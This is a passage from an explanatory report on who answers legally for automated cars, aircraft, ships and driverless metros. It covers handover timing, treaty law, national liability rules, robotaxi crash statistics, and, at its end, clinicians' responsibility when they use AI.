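Neither method helps if the original entry was false. If a manufacturer's software recorded every takeover one second early, the chain would still be intact and every copy would match. Regulators therefore need to test the recorder as well, for example by staging handovers on a track and comparing the logged times with an independent clock.

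### Attention and understanding

An accurate log of who was in control does not show what that person noticed. In the Tempe case, records showed what Rafaela Vasquez's phone was streaming, but not whether she was watching it.

Cameras that follow a driver's eyes help, but some drivers in the track experiment described earlier hit an object while looking at it. The UN rules use where a driver is looking as one sign that she is ready to take over. The countries that want a clearer handover also want her to have responded appropriately. This would be better evidence, since someone who steers around an obstacle has almost certainly noticed it.

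Logs are also poor evidence of what a person understood. A driver who knocks the wheel with her knee might switch the system off without realising it. The log would correctly show that she had taken over, even though she still believed the car was driving itself. A record that the car sounded a chime and displayed a message would show that she had a chance to find out, but not that she understood.

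It can be just as hard to find out why the machine acted as it did. In October 2026 Japan raised this problem with the UN working group in relation to "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan was concerned that investigators may struggle to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the root cause of an accident. If a car killed a child, a log might prove that the system was driving and that the child was in plain view of the camera, without showing why the car failed to brake. The parents would know which company was accountable, but the company might not be able to tell them why the car hit their child.

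## Who must control, or answer for, an automated road vehicle

A log may prove that software was driving when a car hit someone, but who answers for the crash depends on traffic law. Much of that law rests on two treaties written with human drivers in mind, the Geneva Convention on Road Traffic of 1949 and the Vienna Convention of 1968. Both require every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must "at all times be able to control" it.

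### What the treaties mean by a driver

Bryant Walker Smith (2020), in *New Technologies and Old Treaties*, counted 133 countries bound by one or both treaties and described three ways of applying them to automated cars. On the strictest reading, a driver is a human who can steer, brake and accelerate, so some automated cars break the requirement to have a driver. On a looser reading, anyone who can choose the destination or tell the car to stop is also a driver, so every automated car can have one. Some countries instead argue that the requirement does not apply to automated driving because the treaties' drafters did not consider it.

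The strict reading fits the words best. A passenger in an ordinary taxi chooses the destination and can ask to stop, but nobody thinks she is driving. A law also doesn't usually lapse because its drafters didn't foresee a new machine. Smith suggests that the strict reading is more likely to appeal to civil-law countries that have copied the Vienna Convention into their traffic codes, and the other readings to common-law countries that have ratified the older treaty.

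The Vienna countries first dealt with driver assistance, in an amendment that took effect in 2016. Under it, an assistance system is compatible with the driver's duty of control if it meets UN technical rules, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. These rules still depended on there being a human driver, but Article 34bis, in force since July 2022, removes that condition for automated driving. Under the wording that Belgium, France, Russia and five other countries set out in UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020), the requirement of a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while the vehicle uses an automated system that complies with technical regulations and with national law on its operation. The system must do all the real-time driving, including watching the road, so driver assistance does not qualify. The article has effect only within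 a country's own territory, so a country that allows driverless cars does not oblige its neighbours to admit them.

The word "deemed" was a compromise. The 1949 treaty contains almost the same requirement, but two-thirds of its parties must accept any amendment, and by 2020 they had never adopted one. Declaring that a driverless car has no driver under the newer treaty would have implied that it also breaks the older one, which binds the United States. With "deemed", each country can decide whether Article 34bis changed the law or only confirmed it. Smith defends this ambiguity because it lets countries stop debating whether automated cars are legal and consider what would make them safe.

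That is a good reason, but the article removes the requirement for a human driver without assigning the driver's duties to anyone else. Smith suggests treating the companies that supervise, update and maintain automated cars as their drivers. National lawmakers have moved some way towards this, and how far they have gone depends on how much of the driving the human still does.

| Who answers for the driving | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Conditional automation (Level 3) | Driverless service (Level 4) |
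|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, under a 2024 Act not yet fully in force | The driver | A company, until the time to take over runs out | A licensed operator and the company behind the system |
| Germany | The driver | The driver, who may look away but must be ready to take over | The vehicle's keeper, who must provide a human supervisor, and the manufacturer |
| China, under a draft law | The driver | The maker or importer while the system is active | The maker or importer |

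### Driver assistance

Under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems, the driver remains responsible even for manoeuvres that the system starts by itself. The car must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel or eyes are on the road, warn the driver if they are not, and stop if the driver ignores the warnings. But UNECE concedes in the regulation's introduction that current monitors cannot directly detect whether a driver is mentally engaged.

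The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objects to newer rules that let drivers take their hands off the wheel but still hold them fully responsible. Its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* argues that people become less attentive as these systems improve. The track experiment described earlier supports this concern. A rule that holds the driver responsible is at least easy to apply, since nobody has to work out who was driving, and the maker can still be held liable, as the verdict in *Benavides* showed.

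Drivers also need to know which kind of system they have. Chinese carmakers have been accused of using the phrase "intelligent driving" to make driver assistance sound like self-driving. According to Sixth Tone, China's draft law would require makers and importers to distinguish the two clearly, and would treat a car using driver assistance as a conventional vehicle.

### The British user-in-charge

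Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously", rather than with driver assistance, only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. The government can authorise a vehicle that does this with acceptable safety and an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules. In its safety principles, the government must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers, which is stricter than matching the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk or texting.

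Each authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, a company with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to this standard. A public register names the company, so anyone can check before a crash who will have to answer for the vehicle.

While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge", someone who is in a position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it. Under section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, she commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. For example, she is not guilty if it runs a red light while she is watching a film. This immunity can continue after she takes over. If the car swings into a cyclist's path and she grabs the wheel just before the impact, she is protected as long as she then drives as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances.

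Section 49 treats her as the driver for other purposes. The immunity does not cover her condition or qualifications, so she must be sober and licensed. It also does not cover unpaid tolls or leaving the car illegally parked. She loses the immunity if she tampers with the equipment to make the system work where it shouldn't. The Act also creates an offence of using an automated vehicle that was obviously in a dangerous state, for example with bald tyres, when the user engaged the system. If someone dies as a result, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

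Under section 48, the user's immunity ends when the time set by a transition demand runs out. But the car must be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, and if an offence results from its failure to do so, she keeps her immunity.

Section 51 requires a user who claims immunity to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that no transition period had expired. If she relies on the exception for a car that failed to cope, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The first burden stops speeding drivers from simply blaming the car. But the user may have to prove her innocence with data from the DSSAD, a recorder that the manufacturer designed and whose clock may be wrong. If the data are missing through no fault of hers, a court could convict her for something the car did. It would be fairer to require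 only some evidence from her and leave prosecutors to obtain the log and prove that she was driving.

While she is immune, nobody else commits the driving offence in her place. The government can instead suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation, even after a single traffic infraction, and it can fine the company. These measures probably do more to prevent another crash than convicting someone who was watching a film, but the bereaved family will not see anyone convicted of dangerous driving.

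Most of this is not yet in force. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024 but left ministers to bring its main provisions into force, and the government plans full implementation in the second half of 2027. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses have approved the safety principles. They planned to allow pilot taxi and bus services from spring 2026 under a separate part of the Act. Until the rest is in force, a person at the wheel of a car in Britain cannot claim a user-in-charge's immunity.

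### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

The British Act does not fix the length of the transition period, but it must be long enough for the user to prepare and take over. UNECE's Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems used only on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h, offers a guide. A treaty record from the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to the regulation. Under it, if the user does not respond to a transition demand, the car must stop itself, but it may not begin stopping until at least ten seconds after the demand unless there has been a severe failure.

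At 130 km/h, a car covers 36.1 metres a second, or 361 metres in ten seconds. It should then normally slow by no more than 4 metres per second each second, so stopping takes

36.1 ÷ 4 ≈ 9 seconds

36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 163 metres

The table combines this timing with the British rules on who answers. It assumes that the car keeps its speed during the transition period, which lasts exactly ten seconds. (The British motorway limit is 113 km/h, so the distances there would be shorter.)

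| Seconds after the demand | Metres travelled | What the car does | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it | None | Drives, and checks that the user is belted and available | The company |
| 0 | 0 | Warns her and stops any film on its built-in screen | The company |
| 4 | 144 | Steps up the warning, with vibration | The company, unless she has taken over |
| 10 | 361 | Switches on its hazard lights and starts to slow | The user, whose immunity has ended |
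| 19 | 524 | Comes to a stop | The user, unless the car stopped unsafely |

Suppose a stalled lorry is 200 metres ahead when the demand sounds, and the car will reach it in about five and a half seconds. If the system is still driving when the car hits the lorry, the user is immune even if she never looked up, because the car must continue to travel safely during the transition period. If she took the wheel after four seconds, she answers for her own driving, but a court would have to consider what a careful driver could have done in the remaining second and a half.

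After ten seconds, section 49 treats her as a driver, but attributes only her own actions to her, not the car's. If she kept reading her book at 130 km/h, a court could well regard that as dangerous driving. If the car swerves into another vehicle while trying to stop, she can rely on the exception for cars that failed to cope.

Ten seconds should be enough for most people, but the slowest drivers in the simulator study described earlier took much longer. A user who was doing her best but needed twelve seconds would lose her immunity two seconds before she was ready. Makers can often avoid this by having the car issue the demand to take over earlier. For an event the car knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, Regulation 157 requires the demand to come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it, which means at least 524 metres before it by the arithmetic above. To give the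 user a minute's notice, the car would have to issue the demand about 2.2 kilometres before the event.

German law gives the user less protection. Under the Road Traffic Act, a person who activates a Level 3 system is still the driver. She may turn her attention away from the road, but she must take over without delay when the car issues a transition demand, or when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer work as intended. If she ignores smoke pouring from the bonnet, she may be at fault even before a transition demand, whereas in Britain she would generally keep her immunity for how the car was driven. The British rule is clearer, and more lenient towards a user who was told by the maker that she could stop watching. But the German rule covers obvious problems that the car fails to detect.

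China's legislature began considering its draft traffic law on 25 August 2026. The manufacturer or importer would be responsible for a violation during automated driving unless it showed that the automated function was not involved. Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, reports that this would apply to Level 3 systems. Britain instead puts the burden of proof on the user, who has to show that she was not driving. The Chinese rule is more sensible on this point because the maker has the engineers and usually the data.

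However, Zheng Fei, the law professor who advised on the draft, told Sixth Tone that it does not resolve who is responsible during a handover. It therefore does not settle who is responsible during the 361 metres. He said it also does not fully address compensation, product liability or criminal liability, although automated vehicles would need the same compulsory insurance as other vehicles.

### Services with no driver

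A passenger in the back of a driverless taxi cannot take over, so someone else must deal with problems on the road. Section 53 of the British Act makes it an offence to use a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it unless, for the whole journey, an authorised driverless feature is engaged and a licensed operator provides oversight. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone. A person who could not reasonably have known that the service was unlicensed has a defence, which should protect most passengers.

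The operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey, and the self-driving entity is responsible for whether the vehicle can drive safely. They may be different companies. If a software fault stops a taxi on a level crossing, the self-driving entity may have to answer for the fault, and the operator for its control room's failure to notice the stop.

Germany requires a human supervisor as well as accountable companies. Since 2021 its Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas, provided that a "technical supervisor" can deactivate the vehicle from outside and authorise manoeuvres that it proposes. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, for example, the supervisor might authorise the vehicle to cross a solid white line to get past it. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously or steer it. A 2022 ordinance requires the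 supervisor to have technical qualifications and a driving licence.

The supervisor can always stop the vehicle, but she cannot make it do something that its software classifies as dangerous. If the manoeuvre she specifies would endanger someone, the vehicle must not carry it out and must bring itself to a safe state. It would therefore be unfair to hold her responsible for the driving as a whole. The law also gives duties to the vehicle's keeper and manufacturer. For injuries caused by automated driving, the keeper's strict liability is capped at €10 million, twice the usual amount.

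In the United States, federal regulators set standards for vehicles but do not approve them before sale, and states decide who may drive. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi after it made an illegal U-turn, but there was no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, Californian police have been able to send the company a notice of the violation, which it must report to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice is not itself a fine, so its effect depends on whether the department acts on it. Texas treats the owner of the automated system as the operator under its traffic laws, and since May 2026 it has required companies to have state authorisation for commercial driverless services.

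Suspending a company's permits can be a more powerful sanction than fining it. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, partly because officials believed that the company had not shown them the whole video. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, a trivial amount for a company of its size. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

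### The UN's approval rules

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted global rules on whether a manufacturer may put an automated system on the road. The rules do not cover driver assistance, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must show this with simulations, track tests and road trials, and pass an audit of their safety management. They must also monitor the system after release and report on its performance.

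The rules distinguish features that rely on a person to take over from features that don't. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, explains that a feature that relies on a person must check that the person is ready before handing over control. Both kinds must be able to bring the car to a safe state by themselves. In April 2026, SAE's *Proposal to clarify MRC for ADSF-2* sought to correct draft guidance that implied a lower standard for driverless features. It would clarify that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe location after leaving the conditions they were designed for.

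Regulation 185, the version for countries that approve vehicles before sale, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Governments can object to it until the end of January 2027, under the United Nations notice described earlier. Countries that apply it will recognise each other's approvals.

The parallel text has no effect in a country until that country adopts it. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that each government is expected to begin incorporating all or part of the text into national rules, and must give its reasons if it decides it cannot. NHTSA asked the public whether the draft conflicted with existing US safety standards. China's representative described a national regulation that is based on the draft but more detailed, according to the meeting record accompanying UNECE's *Proposal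 for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

Approval does not determine who is liable. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving, and that countries should harmonise the role of the "fallback user". Harmonisation deserves more attention than it has had, because two countries could recognise the same approval of the same car, and its user could be immune from prosecution in one and legally a driver in the other.

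### How often robotaxis crash

The strongest published evidence that a car can do without a driver comes from Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), written by company employees, covers driving with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crashes, taken from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, with a human benchmark based on police crash records and traffic estimates from the same cities, adjusted for where Waymo's cars drive. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 85 per cent lower overall, but this figure is based on very few Waymo crashes.

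Waymo later published figures for 96 million miles, up to June 2025, showing 80 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. Part of that gap depends on an adjustment. Human drivers do not report every crash to the police, and the comparison assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes are missing from the records. Without that correction, Waymo's rate would be

0.20 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 0.29

of the human rate, a reduction of about 71 per cent. So the result does not depend on the adjustment, though its size does.

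Insurance claims provide a separate check because they reflect whether anyone thought the car was liable. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) compared Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles with those expected from human drivers over the same distance. Waymo had two injury claims, both still open at the time, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. Waymo employees helped with this study too, but their partner, the insurer Swiss Re, supplied the human figures from its own claims data.

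Deaths are too rare for these studies to settle. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no worse than American drivers, who then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A single death increases the required distance, even if someone else caused it. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, killing a person in another vehicle.

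Waymo's results also do not apply to every automated car. Its cars drove mostly on city streets in places with mild weather, and staff could advise them remotely, so the results provide little evidence about a Level 3 car handing control to its owner at 130 km/h. Other companies may have worse software. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not prove that a car meets the British standard of a careful and competent driver, though a reduction of 80 per cent makes that fairly likely in the conditions Waymo drove in.

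Crash rates can also miss dangerous driving that has not yet hurt anyone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Regulators therefore need records of traffic violations as well as crashes. Californian police can now at least report the violations they see.

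## Commanders of aircraft and ships, and trains without drivers

Lawmakers are still working out who is accountable for a car when nobody is driving it. Aircraft and ships have long had a simpler arrangement, in which one named person is in command and is accountable for the whole journey, even when somebody else or an autopilot is steering. Many city metros carry passengers with no driver or commander on the train, and few people consider them unaccountable.

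### What a commander has to do

The US rule *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, published in the eCFR, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and gives her final authority over its operation. *Who's the boss*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), adds that she may break the flying rules in an emergency that requires immediate action. An annex to the Chicago Convention on international civil aviation makes her responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not", so a captain who lets the first officer land is still responsible for the landing.

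A ship's master has a similar position. Under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, neither the owner nor anyone else may stop her from making a decision she judges necessary for safety. This protection makes it fairer to hold her responsible, because her employer might otherwise overrule her to save fuel or arrive on time.

Commanders do not have to pay continuous attention. A ship's master, for example, sleeps while a qualified officer keeps watch. In 2015 the American cargo ship El Faro sank in a hurricane with all 33 people on board, after its captain had spent about eight hours of the night in his cabin. Two officers rang him from the bridge about the storm, and one suggested a safer route, but he kept to his course. The NTSB attributed the sinking mainly to his decisions, though it also criticised the company's oversight. Although he was not steering or watching the weather, he had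 the power to change course and his officers had given him a reason to do so.

A commander needs both the power to decide and enough time to use it. The captain of Air France Flight 447 had left the cockpit to rest a few minutes before the airspeed sensors iced up. He returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft had already stalled. It would be unfair to hold him responsible for the first wrong control inputs, but investigators could fairly ask how well he had prepared the two pilots he left in charge.

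A commander must be reachable in time to make the important decisions, and must leave someone or something competent in charge until then. For most of history, commanders could do this only by being on board.

### One pilot at the controls

Airliners carry a second pilot as well as a commander. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a three-year study of whether airlines could fly with fewer pilots, citing technological progress and the industry's needs. The study covered two arrangements. In "extended minimum crew operations", two pilots handle take-off and landing, and one flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. In "single pilot operations", one pilot flies the whole way.

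*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes flight simulator tests of the first arrangement, in which researchers measured pilots' workload, situational awareness and decision making, both in normal flight and when equipment failed. African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes the study's final report, published in June 2025, which concluded that nobody could currently show that the arrangement was as safe as flying with a normal crew. According to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), a lone pilot might become incapacitated, tired or drowsy, and would have nobody to check her actions.

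An outside organisation carried out the risk assessment in EASA's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, so its views are not formally the agency's, but EASA acted on them. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reported that the agency had paused work on new rules. EASA will reconsider only when manufacturers have developed and tested "smart cockpit" systems that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and act as a backup.

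Airliners with two pilots have an excellent safety record, so it is reasonable to require those who want to remove one to show that flights would be as safe. Failing to show this does not mean that flights with one pilot are dangerous.

Airliners need a second pilot to catch errors and to take over if the first collapses. Accountability doesn't require one, because a lone pilot would be an easily identified commander, and many small aircraft already fly with one pilot. If a machine could do both jobs equally well, accountability would not justify keeping the second pilot. But if the remaining pilot then fell asleep on a night flight, accountability would be a reason to examine the airline's responsibility as well, because the airline would have chosen to leave the pilot alone.

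### Pilots working with AI

A 2024 EASA concept paper sets out a scale for AI in aviation based on how much authority the human keeps, whereas the driving levels sort systems by who performs the task. The examples below concern an airliner approaching a storm.

| Level | Example | The human's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | The system highlights the storm on a display | Full |
| 1B, assistance | It suggests a route around the storm | Full |
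| 2A, cooperation | It flies the route that the pilot chooses | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | It chooses and flies a route while the pilot supervises | Partial |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | It does the same, and the pilot steps in only when alerted | Limited |
| 3B, unsupervised automation | It does the same with no human supervision | None |

The paper's detailed guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2. Even Level 2B fits awkwardly with the law on commanders, because the pilot in command would share authority with the software but remain legally responsible for the whole flight. If responsibility should not exceed authority, regulators will have to either let her override the system whenever she likes or accept that she is responsible for less. At Level 3B, she would be responsible for nothing during the flight, except perhaps the decision to depart.

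### One person and several drones

Under the American rules for small drones, a "remote pilot in command" on the ground has the same direct responsibility and final authority as a pilot on board. She must normally be able to see the drone and, unless she has a waiver, may command only one at a time.

European law defines a remote pilot as someone who flies the drone by hand or monitors its course and can change it at any time. For riskier flights that need official authorisation, the company must designate a remote pilot for each flight, unless the flight is autonomous, meaning that nobody can intervene. For autonomous flights, the company must make sure that its procedures allocate the pilot's tasks and responsibilities properly. The Federal Aviation Administration proposed something similar in August 2025 for drones flying out of sight. A company would appoint an operations supervisor to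 answer for its flights as a whole, and flight coordinators to watch the drones and intervene when necessary.

The main difficulty with overseeing several drones is that two may need help at once. Suppose one person oversees twenty drones, and each needs her attention for one minute in every hour, at random. When one drone needs her, the probability that at least one of the other nineteen does too is

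1 − (59/60)¹⁹ ≈ 0.27

With five drones, it would be about 0.07. These figures are optimistic because problems tend to happen at the same time. A thunderstorm or a network failure could affect all twenty drones in the same minute. If she saves one drone while another falls and injures a cyclist, she may have done as well as anyone could. The company decided how many drones to give her, so it should answer for the injury.

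### The master ashore

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the code applies to cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026, but is not mandatory.

Under the text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), a human master should remain responsible for the ship however it operates, and should have the means to intervene. The master can be on board or at a remote operations centre ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. The master must approve the voyage plan before an autonomous navigation system uses it, and the system should alert the master if conditions require a change. Anyone who overrides the system should be able to take control immediately.

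Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time. For example, a centre in Rotterdam could hand a ship over to a centre in Singapore. The new master should have enough time to understand the ship's situation before taking responsibility, and both the ship and the centre should show where the ship is being controlled from. These rules are clearer than those for cars, partly because a ship's handover can usually wait until the new master is ready.

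The code has no clause on whether one master may command several ships at once, but it provides for one centre operating several. Each ship needs its own document on minimum staffing, the centre needs an approved plan for dividing the watches, and staff should be able to pass a ship's alerts to a colleague. Since a master should be on board any ship that carries people, one master could presumably command several ships at once only if none of them carried people.

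Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), a draft submission with other governments and seafarers' organisations, explains how the gap arose. An IMO working group had supported the idea of one master for several ships in principle, but nobody had discussed the necessary conditions in detail. The draft suggested leaving the question to an "experience-building phase" after the voluntary code. According to IMO, the committee also decided in May 2026 that the code did not yet need separate provisions on delegating the master's duties. This omission is more serious because a master with five ships would have to delegate most of her work.

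Working from a draft of the code, Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction between calling ships autonomous and requiring humans to oversee them. The contradiction is less serious than it looks, because a system can choose a course without human intervention while a master keeps the power to overrule it, as she does with an officer on watch. Friedman has a stronger objection to a clause that expects operators always to be prepared to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". The takeover experiments with drivers suggest that nobody can promise that.

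She also points out that the law of the sea defines marine pollution as something humans introduce, so a spill caused by an autonomous ship might not count as pollution. But the definition includes pollution that humans cause indirectly, which should cover a company that sends out a ship full of oil.

The IMO plans to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). Several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036. One government also wanted the preamble to emphasise liability, possibly including no-fault liability for the more autonomous ships. This would help victims more than a rule about the master, because a master could rarely pay for the loss of a ferry.

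### When the ship cannot reach its master

A master ashore depends on a communication link. *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* (Albrecht, Braun and colleagues, 2024) argues that this dependence makes meaningful human control unworkable for some vessels. Bandwidth at sea is low, and radio waves barely penetrate water, so operators of underwater vehicles have to use cables, which limit the vehicles' range, or sound, which travels through seawater at only about 1,500 metres a second. If a vehicle is 6 kilometres away, a request for approval takes four seconds to reach the operator and her reply takes another four, so she cannot usefully approve each turn around an obstacle.

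The paper sets a stricter test for control than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do. It requires a person to take part in every ethically important decision, so choosing when and how to use the system is not enough. An underwater vehicle that is out of contact is therefore outside meaningful human control, whereas on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account it could remain under control if it responded to the right reasons and someone ashore understood its limits and accepted responsibility for them. Albrecht and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion by different reasoning. They think other safeguards can replace human control where the risk is demonstrably low and there are no special ethical concerns.

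For surface ships, a satellite link is fast enough for most decisions, and the greater danger is losing it. In a ten-minute outage, a ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 4.6 kilometres. To address the loss of a link, the IMO code requires "fallback states", which designers define and test beforehand. If the ship loses contact after a security incident, or the connection becomes too poor for safe operation, it might slow down, hold its position or head for open water.

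No fallback is safe in every situation. A ship that stops in a busy strait becomes an obstacle, and one that loses power in a storm can turn side-on to the waves. Under the code as IMO adopted it, people with relevant expertise should therefore assess the risks of each fallback, and a ship may need more than one as a result.

The code makes the master responsible "at all times", which would include an outage. If the ship hits a fishing boat while the master's screen is blank, she has neither the information nor the working controls that would make it fair to blame her for the collision. She could fairly answer for approving a route through an area with poor coverage. The company and the system's makers should answer for a badly chosen fallback. Investigators would need good records to tell these failings apart, but the code requires ships to keep their operating logs for only 30 days, and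 some voyages last longer.

### Trains with nobody in the cab

Railway engineers classify metros by grades of automation. In every grade described below, equipment can brake a train that goes too fast or passes a stop signal.

| Grade | Moving and stopping | Closing the doors | Handling emergencies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Many older metros |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | London's Victoria line |
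| 3 | System | Attendant on board | Attendant on board | London's Docklands Light Railway |
| 4 | System | System | System, with control-room staff | Copenhagen Metro |

A Grade 4 train may have no staff on board. Lille opened a metro of this kind in 1983, decades before driverless taxis carried passengers.

The trains could run unattended so early because their task is much simpler than a car's. Fences, tunnels and often platform doors keep people off the track, so the system rarely has to recognise a child or guess what a cyclist will do. The signalling system tells each train how far the track ahead is clear. A train travelling at 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres a second, that can slow by 1 metre per second each second needs at least

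22.2² ÷ (2 × 1) ≈ 246 metres

to stop. The system never lets the train run so far that it has less than this distance left. If the train loses contact and receives no further permission, it brakes. A communication failure that would leave a ship's master helpless merely makes passengers late.

Stopping is not always safe, even on a metro. In 2003 an arsonist set fire to a train at a station in Daegu, South Korea. A second train pulled in beside it and stayed there. Its driver removed the control key, which closed the doors and shut many passengers inside. The fire killed 192 people. Operators therefore generally want a burning train to continue to the next station if it can, and control room staff need the authority and information to keep other trains away. But these staff oversee a network, and none of them commands a particular train.

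When an unattended train causes harm, there is usually an obvious organisation to answer for it. In June 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had stopped the command to change direction from reaching the motors. The operator's president apologised publicly, and the company put drivers on its trains while it fixed the fault. Passengers learned what had happened and the trains were repaired, even though there was no driver to blame.

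The company could do this because it ran the trains and stations and was responsible for the line. A victim does not have to work out whether a carmaker, a road authority or another driver was at fault, as they might after a car crash. The operator may later argue with the train's supplier, but the passengers need not wait for the result.

### Which differences accountability explains

| | Airliner | Cargo ship | Unattended metro |
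|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Airspace shared with other aircraft | Sea shared with anything from tankers to kayaks | Closed track |
| Organisations involved | Airline, airports and air traffic services | Shipowner, ports and other vessels | Mostly one operator |
| Safe stopped state | None until it lands | Sometimes | Usually |
| Human with final authority | Pilot in command, on board | Master, on board or ashore | None for each train |

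Accountability does not require a commander on board, since unattended metros are acceptable without one. A metro operator can explain an accident, compensate the victims and correct the fault, and an airline could do the same if its aircraft had no pilot. However, an airline cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air while somebody works out what has gone wrong. This is a safety reason for having a pilot on board, and it would no longer apply if software could reliably land the aircraft after any failure that a human crew could survive.

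Safety also explains why a ship's master should be on board when other people are, since she can organise firefighting or an evacuation far better from the deck than from an office. An empty ship has nobody to evacuate, so IMO could let the master work ashore. Having a named master still helps safety somewhat, because somebody has to deal with situations that the designers did not foresee, but a team of operators could do that. Accountability better explains why the code insists on exactly one responsible master at a time. When a ship passes through several countries' waters and its owner is a shell company, coast guards and investigators need to know whose decision counted.

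The shared surroundings also matter for accountability. A collision between two ships may involve two owners, two flag states and a port's traffic controllers, each with an interest in blaming the others. Investigators can start with the commander, though they should also look beyond her. On a metro, the single operator already gives them a starting point.

A commander can also refuse to sail into a hurricane when her employer wants the cargo delivered, and the law protects her refusal. This power is harder to transfer to a company, because the people weighing the danger may be those who would lose money from the delay. Metro operators also face this conflict, but stopping a train for ten minutes costs them little. A shipping company that replaced its masters with software would need somebody ashore with the same right to refuse.

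## Why clinicians keep the final decision when they use AI

A doctor is in much the same position as a ship's master. She can take advice from anyone, including software, but she decides on the treatment, answers for it, and can refuse to do something she thinks would harm the patient. Unlike the master, she may be overseeing software that makes the central judgement better than she does.

### How the law makes the doctor answerable

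American states let only licensed people practise medicine, and software generally cannot hold a licence. When a hospital uses a diagnostic program, a clinician usually needs to adopt the program's conclusion, except for a few systems that regulators let diagnose on their own. In Japan, a 2018 health ministry notification explicitly treats AI as a tool and leaves final responsibility for a diagnosis with the physician, according to *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*.

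American courts have traditionally judged doctors in negligence claims by what other doctors normally do, though some now ask what a reasonable doctor would do. Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that under the English test from *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. The courts added in *Bolitho* (1997) that this opinion must stand up to logic. None of these tests requires the doctor to have been right, so she can make a fatal mistake without being liable for it.

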